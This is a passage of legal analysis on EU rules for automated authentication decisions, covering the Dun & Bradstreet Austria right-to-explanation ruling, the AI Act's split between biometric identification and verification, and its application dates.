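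Many authentication decisions fall outside these rules. If Dana's phone rejects her face and she types a code instead, the effect is trivial, but losing access to paid work is much more serious. A case can also fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions if a person genuinely made the decision, so the courts in Amsterdam had to consider what Uber's risk team actually did.

The EU Court of Justice explained the right to information in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

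The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The word "actually" also seems to exclude an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't reflect how the company reached its decision. The AWS system described earlier might have trouble meeting this standard, because it explained one model and used a different formula to decide.

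Under a ruling on credit scoring, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A company might handle details that would help an impostor in the same way, showing a regulator the exact threshold and features while giving the applicant a less detailed account. The ruling did not settle how much a login service may withhold.

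The EU's AI Act lists remote biometric identification, which works out who someone is by comparing them with a database, as a high-risk use. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be. Dana's phone therefore falls outside the high-risk category, and a courier's selfie check normally would too.

For remote identification, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for ordinary verification. People affected by certain high-risk systems can ask what part the system played in a decision. A selfie check might still come under the Act's category for managing workers if a company used it to decide who could keep working.

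The Act's bans, which include most real-time remote identification by police in public places, have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on high-risk uses such as remote identification were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A delay would not affect a system that only verifies a claimed identity, unless the system is high-risk for another reason.

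PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Dutch authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation. It also reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed EU reforms, would rewrite the GDPR's article on automated decisions.

These duties to give reasons are not evidence that explanations help people find errors. Lawmakers can reasonably impose them for fairness, or so that people can challenge decisions, even if the reasons rarely change the outcome. The experiments with reviewers don't show that the duties are pointless either, because they did not test people contesting decisions about themselves. Those people have a strong motive to check the reasons and often know facts that a reviewer doesn't.

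The duty mainly helps correct false rejections, since the person refused is the one likely to invoke it. After a false acceptance, the rightful user may not know there was a decision to ask about.
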